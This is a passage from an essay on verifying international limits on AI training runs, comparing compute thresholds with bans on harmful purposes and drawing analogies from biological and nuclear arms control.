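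MIRI's draft addresses this by restricting research that would make AI more capable or undermine verification. Purpose would still matter to some extent, because the draft would allow safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars. An official would have to decide whether a new training method was for better cars or for more general AI. Scher and colleagues reduce the need for such judgements by limiting monitored runs to approved methods, such as those on a published list. An inspector who found an unlisted method would have evidence of forbidden research without needing to know why it was developed. But somebody would still have to choose the approved methods, and useful ones might wait a long time for approval.

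Three examples show what each kind of rule would miss:

| Training run | Under a compute limit | Under a ban on harmful purposes |
|---|---|---|
| A very large run for a medical model | Forbidden, even if it is harmless | Allowed, if the verifier believes the developer |
| A very large run for a model that finds software flaws | Forbidden for every customer | Depends on a customer whom the executives may conceal |
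| A small run of 10^21 FLOP that teaches a copied model to design pathogens | Allowed | Forbidden, but very hard to detect |

The small run is a serious problem for both compute limits and rules based on purpose. Sixteen chips could finish it in less than two days, and a compute limit low enough to stop it would also stop much ordinary research. Those who favour rules based on purpose are right that such a run matters, but their rule may be impossible to enforce unless someone involved reports the run. Baker and colleagues doubt that human sources would be reliable for small projects, because so few people need to know about them.

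The history of arms control gives some support to rules that govern acts rather than intentions. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an activity's legality depends on its purpose, and the Soviet Union violated the convention on a huge scale for well over a decade. Nuclear inspectors mostly check quantities of material, and their strongest system has a much better record. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the convention had no inspectors and germs are easier to conceal than nuclear facilities. Still, a rival state is more likely to accept a finding that a training run used 5 × 10^24 FLOP than one that its leaders had bad intentions.

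It seems better, then, to base penalties on acts and to use evidence about purpose to decide whom to investigate and which exceptions to grant. Some restrictions on purpose can also be written as rules about things a verifier can observe. Baker and colleagues give the example of a limit on military models, which an agreement could express as a limit on training with weapons data. A developer could break that rule without any military purpose, or follow it and still sell the model to an army, but a verifier could at least check the data.

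Even under a strict limit on what developers do, inspectors would need notice of planned runs, because the 100,000-chip cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.
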